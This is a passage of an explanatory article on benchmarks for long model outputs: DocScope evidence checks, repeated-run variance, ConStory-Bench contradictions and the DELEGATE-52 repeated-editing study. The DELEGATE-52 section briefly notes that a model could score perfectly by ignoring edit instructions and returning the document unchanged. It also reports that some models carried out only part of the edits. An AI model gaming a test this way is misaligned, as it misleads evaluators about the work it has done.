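The same distinction applies to *DocScope*, a benchmark by Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) with 1,124 questions about 273 documents averaging 51 pages. Models had to answer each question and identify the pages, the regions on those pages and the facts that supported the answer. Judge models then checked one item at a time against evidence that people had prepared, for example by deciding whether an extracted fact was consistent with it. Feng and colleagues chose the judges by comparing their labels with human ones.

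Checking facts one by one works for single facts, but a whole report can fail even if every fact passes. Suppose one section says that an accident injured 12 people and another says 15, each figure copied correctly from a different source. Both figures would pass, but the report contradicts itself. This method also cannot reveal that the report left out the main cause of the accident, or spent ten pages on a minor one. Even if a judge rarely errs on a single fact, its errors add up over a long report.

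Feng and colleagues also found that a model can give a correct final answer without sound evidence. Only 29% of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with complete supporting evidence, and for 19% the evidence was completely unreliable. A judge that checks only the final answer would miss these problems, much as a general similarity score misses most damage from repeated editing. Accuracy was also lower when the evidence lay on pages far apart.

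### What repeated runs reveal

A single verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. A model that chooses between A and B assigns each a probability, but the user sees only the letter. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, used the same prompt 100 times to ask GPT-4o which of two business models was better. The probability of A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. If the model always gave its more likely answer, all 100 verdicts would be A and the judgment would look certain. If it chose at random according to those probabilities, its chance of picking B would be between 8% and 32% on each run.

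Repeating the same prompt does not reveal a bias that affects every run. Camuffo and colleagues found that a prompt stating that Elon Musk backed one business model moved the result by about 13 percentage points, compared with the same statement about an unknown person. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved it by up to 28 points. The choice of language model had an even larger effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked business model A in every run, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked B in 85% of runs. These figures come from older language models and a single pair of short descriptions, so they show that such effects can be large but don't establish their usual size.

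When a model chooses between two labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least three wordings of the question with ten runs of each, and preferably 20 runs on two models. Stable results still need checking against human judgments. Subramanian sent 50 JudgeBench questions to Jev 1.14 twice, and all 50 verdicts stayed the same, but the model's accuracy on the benchmark was about 82%.

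## Contradictions in long stories written by models

A model that writes a long text can contradict itself, for example by changing a character's age between chapters. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, to measure how often this happens. Because the model invents most of the facts in a story, a checker can find contradictions by comparing parts of the story, without an outside source.

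### The prompts and the error categories

Li and colleagues collected stories and writing requests from seven public datasets and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, turn them into prompts. Of these prompts, 751 give only a minimal plot idea, such as a dog with chronic pancreatitis that has to give up table scraps. Another 432 provide the opening of a story, 422 provide an outline, and 395 specify both the beginning and the end. The researchers tested 33 systems: 28 proprietary and open models, three models trained for long texts, and two systems that plan and write in several steps.

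They sorted contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | The same journey takes two days, then a week |
| Characters | 4 | A character forgets having met someone |
| World and setting | 3 | A spell breaks the story's own rules of magic |
| Facts and details | 3 | A name, number or eye colour changes |
| Narration and style | 3 | The narrator switches from "I" to "she" mid-scene |

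### How ConStory-Checker finds a contradiction

ConStory-Checker is the judge that scores the stories. It also runs on o4-mini and works in four steps:

1. It reads the story with a separate prompt for each category and copies out sentences that might conflict with something else.
2. It compares these sentences in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the subtype and the reason.
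4. It puts the results in a fixed format, so that a person can look up both passages.

In one story, the sixth paragraph describes a man called Dorian with "blue eyes blazing with barely restrained fury". In the 17th, Kael looks at his twin, and the two have "matching emerald eyes". The checker must identify the twin as Dorian to detect the contradiction, which it then classifies as an appearance mismatch.

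Two other examples that Li and colleagues present as successes look doubtful. In one, the narrator began hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later reports having hitchhiked for about six years. The checker treated the first statement as a claim of ten years of hitchhiking, but both statements are true if the story takes place around 1996. In the other, an opera house is a ruin in one passage and full of life in another, which may describe an earlier night. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell intentional contradictions, such as a surprise ending, from mistakes.

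To validate the checker, they had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker found 550 of them, a recall of 55%, with a precision of 88%. Recall was highest for facts and details, at 62.5%, and lowest for narration and style, at 35%. Two professional web novelists found an average of about 139 errors, or 14%, with a precision of 66%. (The paper's text gives a human recall of 17%.)

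However, the novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. A careful editor with more time would probably find more errors. The test also can't measure how well the checker finds errors that models make by accident, which may be less obvious than planted ones.

### Adjusting for length

Every prompt specified a length of at least 8,000 words. GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's averaged 9,050, yet both models averaged 0.09 errors per story. To account for length, Li and colleagues divide the number of errors by the number of words and multiply by 10,000, so two errors in 8,000 words give an error density of 2.5. A model's score is the average error density of its stories, which is 0.113 for GPT-5 and 0.711 for GPT-4o.

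The word "errors" is misleading here because the released code counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once, as Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the official checker in the same way. A story that gets five characters' ages wrong would therefore count as having one error.

Density also gives a flawless 800-word story the same perfect score as a flawless 8,000-word one. As a second measure, Li and colleagues divide a story's word count by one plus its number of errors, rank the systems on each prompt, and average the ranks. This measure favours long stories. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500, while a flawless 4,000-word story scores 4,000.

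The table shows ten of the systems, with the lowest error density first. The paper's text and tables differ slightly on a few figures, but not enough to change the order.

| System | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 | 7.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 4.90 |
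| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 | 8.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 | 6.39 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 | 5.45 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 | 13.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 17.59 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 | 6.94 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 | 18.07 |

GPT-5 leads on both measures, but the ranking of the other systems depends heavily on the measure. For example, DOME, one of the two multi-step systems, has almost twice the error density of GLM-4.6 but a better average rank, because its stories are longer.

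Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, ran the same kind of test on newer models, using 38 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. GPT-5.5 had an error density of 0.067, GPT-5.4 0.193, Claude Opus 4.7 0.199 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.520. If the stories were the requested length, GPT-5.5's score would amount to only two or three errors in the whole sample.

Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with modified instructions, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4, about 80 times GPT-5.5's score. Most of that gap probably comes from the judging. When Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of sentences that agreed, their judge still reported the type of contradiction under test in a quarter of cases. Scores are therefore comparable only when the judge and its instructions are the same.

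### Whether longer stories have a higher error rate

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. This fits accumulation at a steady rate, since amplification would make the count rise faster than the length.

But a judge that misses more errors in longer stories could hide such a rise. Wan and Chen saw signs of this when they had a judge read complete stories. The judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000 words, so the count grew only two and a half times while the text grew five times longer.

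They then had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and report only contradictions that appeared in those words. With this method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged all 120 planted contradictions, even when the two statements were about 100,000 words apart. The planted statements were explicit, so the judge may still miss subtle conflicts.

Wan and Chen had GPT-5.6 Luna write chapter by chapter from a summary of the earlier chapters. This time they counted every reported contradiction, not just the subtypes. The density rose from 6.7 in stories of 10,000 words to 9.0 at 20,000, then hardly changed, reaching 9.4 at 100,000. The first increase may come partly from the method, because in the shortest stories the judge also scored the opening chapters, which have little earlier text to contradict.

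Small samples can suggest a trend where there is none. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts at each length. From 3,000 to 6,000 words, Grok-4-Fast's error density fell from 1.39 to 0.48, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.47 to 1.20. One extra error in a single 3,000-word story changes the average at that length by about 0.17. None of these studies compared the same story with and without an early error, so they can't rule out that early errors lead to more errors later.

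### The most common errors and where they appear

Contradictions about facts and time were the most common for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.224 for facts and 0.128 for time, compared with 0.043 or less in each of the other categories. Time has six subtypes, which gives more opportunities to count a contradiction, but facts have only three, so the number of subtypes can't explain why factual contradictions were the most common. Facts and time were also the top two categories in Wan and Chen's tests with newer models.

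Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their own averages are mostly earlier. For six of the seven subtypes they list, the contradicting statement appears on average 34% to 49% of the way through, and the original fact at 20% to 24%. If the two statements were at random positions, the averages would be about 33% for the original fact and 67% for the contradicting statement. The contradictions the checker finds therefore come earlier than chance would predict, either because models make them earlier or because the checker misses more of the late ones.

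The distance between two contradictory statements depends on the type of error. For contradictions about geography, it averages 31% of the story's length, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For switches in narrative perspective, it is under 5%, or about 420 words. Comparing neighbouring paragraphs could catch many perspective errors but would miss most geographical ones.

Some categories of error also tend to occur in the same stories. Errors about facts have a correlation of 0.304 with errors about characters, 0.255 with errors about the world and 0.176 with errors about time, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Style errors are almost unrelated to the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that the related categories share a cause, but the judge may also be counting one mistake several times. In Wan and Chen's tests, the judge assigned a single planted contradiction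 to about four subtypes on average.

### Uncertainty about the next token

Before a model writes a token, it gives each possible token a probability. Token-level entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. If one token has a probability of 100%, the entropy is 0 bits. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 1 bit, and if four are equally likely, it is 2 bits. In general, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible tokens, where p is each token's probability. Suppose a model is about to name an eye colour and gives "blue" a probability of 50%, "green" 25% and "brown" 25%. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.5 bits.

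Li and colleagues calculated the average entropy for two small open models. For Qwen3-4B, it was 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in the passages with errors, which is 19% higher. For Qwen3-30B, it was 1.14 bits over whole stories and 1.28 in the passages with errors, or 12% higher. The difference in the larger model is equivalent to having 2.4 equally likely options instead of 2.2.

They conclude that models make more wrong choices when they are less certain. The correlation is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. Contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which may be hard to predict even when the model gets them right. Whole stories also contain many words that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase. A fairer comparison would be between sentences that repeat an established name or number correctly and sentences that get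 it wrong. A model can also contradict itself confidently if it has lost track of the original fact.

The averages also don't show how useful entropy would be as a warning. Li and colleagues propose checking the text whenever entropy passes a threshold, but they don't report how many errors this would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. Because the difference is so small and each story has so few errors, false alarms could easily outnumber real errors. *ConWriter* uses uncertainty more cautiously, to choose which scenes to check more thoroughly, and relies on other checks to decide whether they contain errors.

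Wan and Chen offer stronger evidence about what causes contradictions, because they varied what the model could look up. They compared two systems that wrote from the same prompts and outlines. The first rewrote a summary after each chapter, while the second kept a structured record of characters and events and could search earlier chapters. In 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second system produced 0.19 confused names per 10,000 words, compared with 0.75 for the first, and 0.65 changes in appearance, compared with 1.32. In separate tests on 20,000-word stories, removing either the record or the access to earlier chapters increased contradictions.

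In one story by GPT-5.6 Luna, an error in the summary carried over into later chapters. Dr. Vale gives her birth year as 1961 in chapter 13, but the summary later lists it as "approximately 1963". By chapter 38, this has become an exact date, 6 February 1963.

### From stories to reports

ConStory-Bench covers only English fiction, not technical or academic writing. Model-written reports also contain contradictions. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes contradictions between sections in research reports, including one on social stratification in China, and *TVIR* (2026) uses a judge model to count the contradictions within a report.

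Models probably lose track of names, dates and numbers in reports too, since a report also has to repeat such details correctly over many pages, but the error rates may differ. A report usually draws on sources that the model can consult again, which should help. In ConStory-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error density of 0.67 when it started from a minimal plot idea, but 0.39 when it continued a supplied opening. But a report can also pick up contradictions from sources that disagree, like the two injury figures in the earlier accident example.

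## Twenty edits in a row in the DELEGATE-52 experiment

A model writing a story can contradict facts it made up itself. When it edits a finished document, much of the job is to leave the existing facts unchanged. The DELEGATE-52 benchmark, built by Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research, measures how much of a document remains intact after 20 edits in a row when nobody checks the result in between.

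### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

One document in the benchmark is an accounting ledger of the non-profit Hack Club. One of the edits is to split it into a separate file for each category of expense. The researchers then told the model to merge the files back into a single ledger in chronological order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content between the two versions is damage. With this method, the researchers did not need to prepare a correct answer for every edit in the benchmark.

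The researchers call this pair of edits a round trip. The idea comes from machine translation, where translating a sentence into another language and back gives a rough check of the translation. A perfect round trip restores the original document, so the researchers could run ten in a row, 20 edits in total, and still know what the final document should contain.

The method only works if a second instruction can undo the first. When an edit reorders a document's sections, for example, the model also has to record the old order in a separate file. No instruction can restore what a summary left out or reverse a general improvement in style, so the benchmark has no such edits. The score covers both halves of the round trip together, so if a payment is missing from the merged ledger, the model may have dropped it while splitting the file or while merging it.

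A model could also get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions and returning the document untouched. To see whether this happened, Laban and colleagues had a GPT-5.4 judge label 12,409 single edits. According to the judge, the models attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of the edits, so they rarely did nothing. But in 16.7% they carried out only part of the instruction. Even in round trips that scored 98 or more, 9.5% of the edits were partial. A partial edit is easier to undo than a complete one, so the benchmark's scores are probably a little too high.

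### How the score works

The reconstruction score measures how similar the document is to the original after a given number of edits. It runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the two have the same content. An edit has to be undone before the two can be meaningfully compared, so there is a score after every second edit.

To calculate the score, the researchers wrote a parser for each type of document, which turns the text into a structured list of its parts. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units, the steps and the tips. A second program compares the two lists, with ingredients and steps counting for 40% each and tips for 20%. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal and ignores the order of the ingredients, but a change from 200 g to 800 g can lower the score sharply. To test the scoring, the researchers deleted parts of documents and checked that the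 score fell at least in proportion. For example, a document missing three of its ten parts could score no higher than 70.

A recipe that kept every ingredient and step but lost its tips would score 80, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the words survived. When Laban and colleagues write that frontier models corrupt 25% of a document's content, they mean an average drop of 25 points on this scale.

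Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so the researchers also tested whether a general measure could replace them. They compared several such measures with the parser scores on 9,851 returned documents. About 4,600 of these were hard cases, within 20% of the original's length. Errors in these documents are harder to detect than in an empty or half-finished file, because a file of the right length can look fine even when it is wrong.

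The best general measure was a GPT-5.4 judge that rated how well the meaning matched. Its ratings had a rank correlation with the parser scores of 0.63 on all documents, but only 0.47 on the hard cases. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the documents in the same order. The earlier figure of less than 25% of the variation comes from squaring 0.47, which gives 0.22. Measures that compare characters or words reached about 0.40 on the hard cases.

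Character-level comparison penalised harmless changes, while the judge models gave high scores to documents that resembled the original but contained serious errors. The second failure is more worrying for anyone who plans to have one model check another's edits by reading both versions. The comparison treats the parser scores as correct, so some of the disagreements may come from parser errors.

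### Documents, edits and models

The benchmark has 310 work environments across its 52 domains, which range from Python code, databases and crystallography to subtitles, genealogy, sheet music, recipes and fiction. Each environment consists of a real document from the internet, 5 to 10 possible edits with their reversals, and a set of distractors on a related topic. In the Hack Club environment, the distractors include a chart of accounts and the organisation's policy on reimbursing expenses, and the other edits include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the ledger by recipient.

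The documents contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 3,750 English words, and the distractors add another 8,000 to 12,000. Together they fit easily into a current context window, so the experiment is long only in its chain of edits.

The researchers tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. For every edit, the model started a new session, received the instruction, the current files and the distractors, and wrote out the changed files. It was never given the original again and had no record of earlier edits. If it changed an amount in the third edit, the ledger it received for the fourth edit contained the wrong amount. Most environments had fewer than ten different edits, so the researchers went through the available ones in random order and then started again.

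### Scores after 20 edits

The table shows 11 of the 19 models, ordered by their final score.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
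| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Scores after the first few edits were a poor guide to scores after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead. Mistral Large 3 started six points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and lost its entire lead.

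Laban and colleagues call a model ready for unsupervised work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python was the only domain in which most models met this threshold, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. In more than 80% of combinations of model and domain, the final score was 80 or lower.

The researchers examined single round trips by GPT-5.2 to find out what makes a document difficult. The model averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files but 89.9 on everyday documents such as recipes. It preserved repetitive files with many numbers and symbols better than ordinary prose. These differences were modest, the strongest being about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a document's style alone only weakly predicts how well the model will preserve it.

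Splitting, merging and sorting material into categories led to lower scores than changing text in place, probably because the model has to keep track of the whole document and can put something in the wrong file or leave it out. Average scores fell from 94.0 for edits that needed one kind of operation to 82.6 for edits that needed five. The Hack Club edit involves several of these difficulties because the model has to sort every payment into a category, split the ledger and later put everything back in order.

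### Larger documents, distractors and tools

In a separate test of document size, the researchers made smaller versions of five documents of about 10,000 tokens, including a ledger, a calendar and a playlist. GPT-5.4 carried out the same edits at every size, without distractors.

| Document size | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4 | 89.9 |
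| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

With only five documents at each size, the scores after two edits are noisy, and the 6,000-token versions happened to do best. After 20 edits there is a clear trend: the score fell by about 3.6 points for each additional 1,000 tokens. That rate can't continue for long, because the score would reach zero before 30,000 tokens. The test can't show where the decline would level off, and a 100-page report is well outside the range of lengths tested.

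The next table compares the final scores of four OpenAI models in the main experiment and in two variations. One variation had no distractors. In the other, the models worked with tools and the distractors were still available.

| Model | Main experiment | No distractors | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 52.1 |
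| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 |

Removing the distractors, which contained nothing the edits needed, helped every model by the end. The effect would have been easy to miss in a short test. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher without distractors, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower.

More surprisingly, all four models did worse with tools, by about six points on average. A model with tools can change one line without writing out the whole file, which should leave less room for accidents. The researchers used a simple harness, the software around a model, that let the models read, write and delete files and run Python programs.

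The comparison is even less favourable to the harness than it first appears. In the main experiment, the models had to read all the distractor files, but with tools they saw only the file names and could choose which to open. GPT-5.4 opened 16% of the distractor files. Its score of 68.3 with tools is therefore better compared with the 77.8 it achieved without distractors than with the 71.5 it achieved with them.

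How the models used the tools explains part of this. GPT-4.1 made 75% of its edits by writing out files by hand, which carries the same risk as working without tools, and only 10% by running code. GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote files by hand for 49%. The models also made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and read two to five times as many tokens as they did without tools, and long inputs cause problems too. The harness had no command for replacing one passage without changing the rest of the file, although a model could write a short program to do that.

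### What happens after 100 edits

The researchers extended the chain to 100 edits for the same four models. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits in this run to 58.7 after 100, and GPT-4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3. The decline slowed but did not stop, with GPT-5.4 losing 13.5 points between the 10th and 50th edits and another 7.5 by the 100th.

The slowdown is probably due in part to the edits repeating. In another experiment, Laban and colleagues compared the usual mixture of edits with chains in which the model did and undid the same edit ten times. GPT-5.4 ended at 66.9 with the mixture and at 87.1, on average, with a single repeated edit. Someone who works on a document for months will keep asking for new changes, so 100 different edits could do more damage than this test found.

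The researchers conclude that each new type of edit introduces its own errors, which then compound. A simpler explanation also fits the gap. Suppose a document has seven possible edits, and six are harmless but one ruins half the document the first time the model tries it. If each chain repeats a single edit, only one chain in seven includes the harmful one, and the average score is about 93. If every chain mixes all seven, every document loses half its content and the average falls to 50, even though no error has made any other error more likely.

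### A few large drops cause most of the damage

Most of the damage comes from large drops in individual documents' scores, even though the average scores fall smoothly. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score drops by at least 10 points. These failures account for about 80% of the damage overall, with shares of 81% for GPT-5.4 and 86% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Many other round trips leave the document almost unchanged.

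After 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had suffered at least one critical failure, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. Critical failures lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points across all its runs, or about 48 points across the 55% that had any. Few documents therefore scored near its final average of 71.5. Many stayed in good condition, and many others lost around half their score.

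Better models differ from weaker ones mainly in having fewer of these large drops. Smaller drops lowered GPT-5.4's score by about six points per run and GPT-4o's by about four, although GPT-4o's documents were usually so badly damaged after a few edits that little remained to lose.

Some large drops in score are easy for a user to notice. If half the payments are missing from a ledger, the file is visibly shorter. To find out how often this happens, the researchers counted the parts of each document before and after editing, in the 38 domains where such a count made sense. Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients, the returned version has nine, and its score is 70. One missing ingredient in ten accounts for 10 of the 30 lost points, which the researchers class as deletion. They class the other 20 points as corruption, meaning that parts are present but wrong.

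Deletion explained 70–73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the count doesn't change when a model drops one ingredient and invents another. In a second analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a smaller gap than in the first analysis. In both analyses, the strongest models mostly altered content, and a wrong amount in a ledger of the right length is hard to spot without checking it against an older copy.

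### Accumulation without proof of amplification

Damage clearly accumulates over the 20 edits. It is harder to tell whether the damage is also amplified, meaning that errors already in the document lead the model to make more.

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion of its remaining score in each of the ten, it would have ended with 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but it ended with 71.5%. The loss shrank from 5.7% of the score in the first round trip to 0.8% in the last. If amplification had been the main cause of the losses, later round trips should have done more damage than earlier ones.

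However, the average can level off even if some documents keep getting worse at the same rate. Suppose that GPT-5.4 lost 17.1% of the remaining score in every round trip on a third of the documents, and nothing on the others. The average would be 94.3% after one round trip and 71.8% after ten, almost exactly what the researchers measured, yet no document's rate of loss would have slowed. Real documents don't divide this neatly, but the critical failures show that they differ greatly. Some could even deteriorate faster and faster without pulling the average below 56%. The repeated edits also flatten the curve.

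Laban and colleagues write that the damage from larger documents "snowballs", because each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Plain accumulation is enough to explain this, since losing an extra 0.7 points on every round trip would add up to 7 points after ten, more than the 3.6 measured. The gap between GPT-5.4's scores with and without distractors grew faster, from 0.4 to 6.3 points, but the initial gap is too small to be a reliable starting point.

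The study does contain one sign that early errors can cause later ones. In the round trips that ended with a score below 20, the GPT-5.4 judge labelled 8% of the edits as no longer possible because earlier errors had removed the material the instruction referred to. For example, a model can't split a ledger by category if an earlier edit has removed the categories. These are the worst cases in the benchmark, though, so we can't infer much from them about a document with a few wrong figures.

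Each session in DELEGATE-52 starts afresh, so earlier mistakes can affect the model only through the document itself. The researchers did not compare runs of the same document with and without an early error, which is how studies test for self-conditioning (a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own).

### Objections and Microsoft's clarification

The paper's title, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, describes a stress test in terms that sound like everyday use. Many people ask a model to correct a paragraph or update a table, but the benchmark's edits rebuild much of the document and then reverse the changes. Nobody checks the result until all the edits are finished, whereas in an office someone might notice after the second edit that the ledger no longer balances.

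Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from 15 May 2026, accepts much of this criticism. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and warns against reading the scores as a measure of a model's overall ability. The researchers did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or would have satisfied users. The clarification also acknowledges that the harness was simplified and does not represent commercial systems built for a particular kind of work.

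The clarification does not change the main results. It puts the loss over 20 edits at roughly 19–34% for strong models, which matches the range from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at under 1% on average for Python files. Microsoft Research adds that production systems can reduce the damage by checking the work as they go and by using tools made for the type of document. This is plausible, especially since much of the damage happens in a few large drops that a check could catch. But the clarification includes no measurements of how much these methods help, and the paper's comparison suggests that a general judge model would miss many of the errors.

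The harness is the weakest part of the evidence. Testing four models with one basic set of tools can't show that tools in general are useless for editing, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. Working with tools lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 by only about three points each, compared with eight or nine for the two older models. The newer models also used code far more often, so a better harness might well reverse the result. The main experiment doesn't depend on the harness, and its results apply to anyone who pastes a document into a chat window and asks for a complete new version.

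The experiment also had no human baseline, such as a measure of how accurately an accountant would split and merge the same ledger ten times. A person could make mistakes too, but would probably copy the payments electronically instead of retyping the whole ledger.

Some of the benchmark's simplifications make the task easier than real work. The documents are short, and every instruction says exactly what to do, whereas real users often leave things out and correct themselves later. Laban and colleagues expect longer documents and vaguer instructions to make the damage worse. They tested longer documents, up to 10,000 tokens, but not vaguer instructions. All the files are plain text, so the results do not cover Word documents or slides, where a model can also damage the formatting.

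### Newer models and safer ways to edit

The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 71.5, compared with 14.7 for a version of GPT-4o released 16 months earlier, so current models would probably score higher than any in the table.

A smaller test in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) gives some idea of how a later model handles a single edit to a file in YAML, a text format that programmers use for software settings. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had to write out the whole file with one change, and did so faithfully in 97.6% of cases. A weaker "flash" model managed this in 2.4%, because it rearranged the layout of the entire file.

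The two benchmarks define an error differently. DELEGATE-52's parsers ignore layout changes that leave the meaning intact, so they might not have counted much of what the flash model did as errors. Even at Sonnet 5's success rate of 97.6% per edit, a file would get through 20 edits without an error only about 62% of the time, assuming each edit succeeds or fails independently of the others.

Asking the model for a list of changed lines instead of a whole file did not solve the problem. Software often rejected the lists because they didn't match the file exactly, and some of the changes it accepted were wrong, without any warning to the user. The problem was solved when the model named the setting and its new value, and an ordinary program made the change. This method scored a perfect 1.000 because the model never wrote any part of the file itself.

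Many edits in DELEGATE-52 are too complicated for a program that changes one value at a time, but the same division of labour could help with some of them. For the Hack Club ledger, the model could assign a category to each payment, and a program could then copy each payment into the file for its category and later merge the files by date. The model might still put a payment in the wrong category, but it could not change the amount.

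## Whether an early mistake causes later ones

DELEGATE-52 could not show whether the first errors in a document caused any of the later ones. Three studies tested this more directly by inserting mistakes into a model's history or notes. They used tasks simple enough for a program to compute the right answer at every step.

### A running sum over many turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their values, add them to its running total and report the new total. For example, if "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, a model that receives these two words first should answer 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the new total should be −39.

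The model has nothing to plan and needs no outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps. Sinha and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update was right, even if it started from a wrong total. For example, if a model has a total of 67 instead of 57 and correctly subtracts 96, that update counts as right for turn accuracy.

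### How long a model can go without a mistake

The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level, s. Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects itself. The chance of H flawless steps is then pᴴ, the same calculation as for a document with many parts. Setting it equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

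pᴴ = s
H × ln(p) = ln(s)
H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps for an even chance of a flawless run (s = 0.5). At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps. A single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model can finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. An even chance is a low standard for a document, and for a 90% chance of no mistakes, the horizons fall to about 10 and 105 steps.

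Real models did worse than the formula suggests. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that early only if its accuracy were as low as about 95.5% per turn.

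Accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on, although larger models stayed accurate for longer. The models made almost no errors in looking up values or adding two numbers when the researchers tested each skill separately, so the difficulty lay mainly in keeping the total up to date.

### Separating length from earlier mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. If every past answer is right, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. They can then measure the effect of mistakes by changing the share of wrong answers and comparing accuracy at turn 100, where length is the same.

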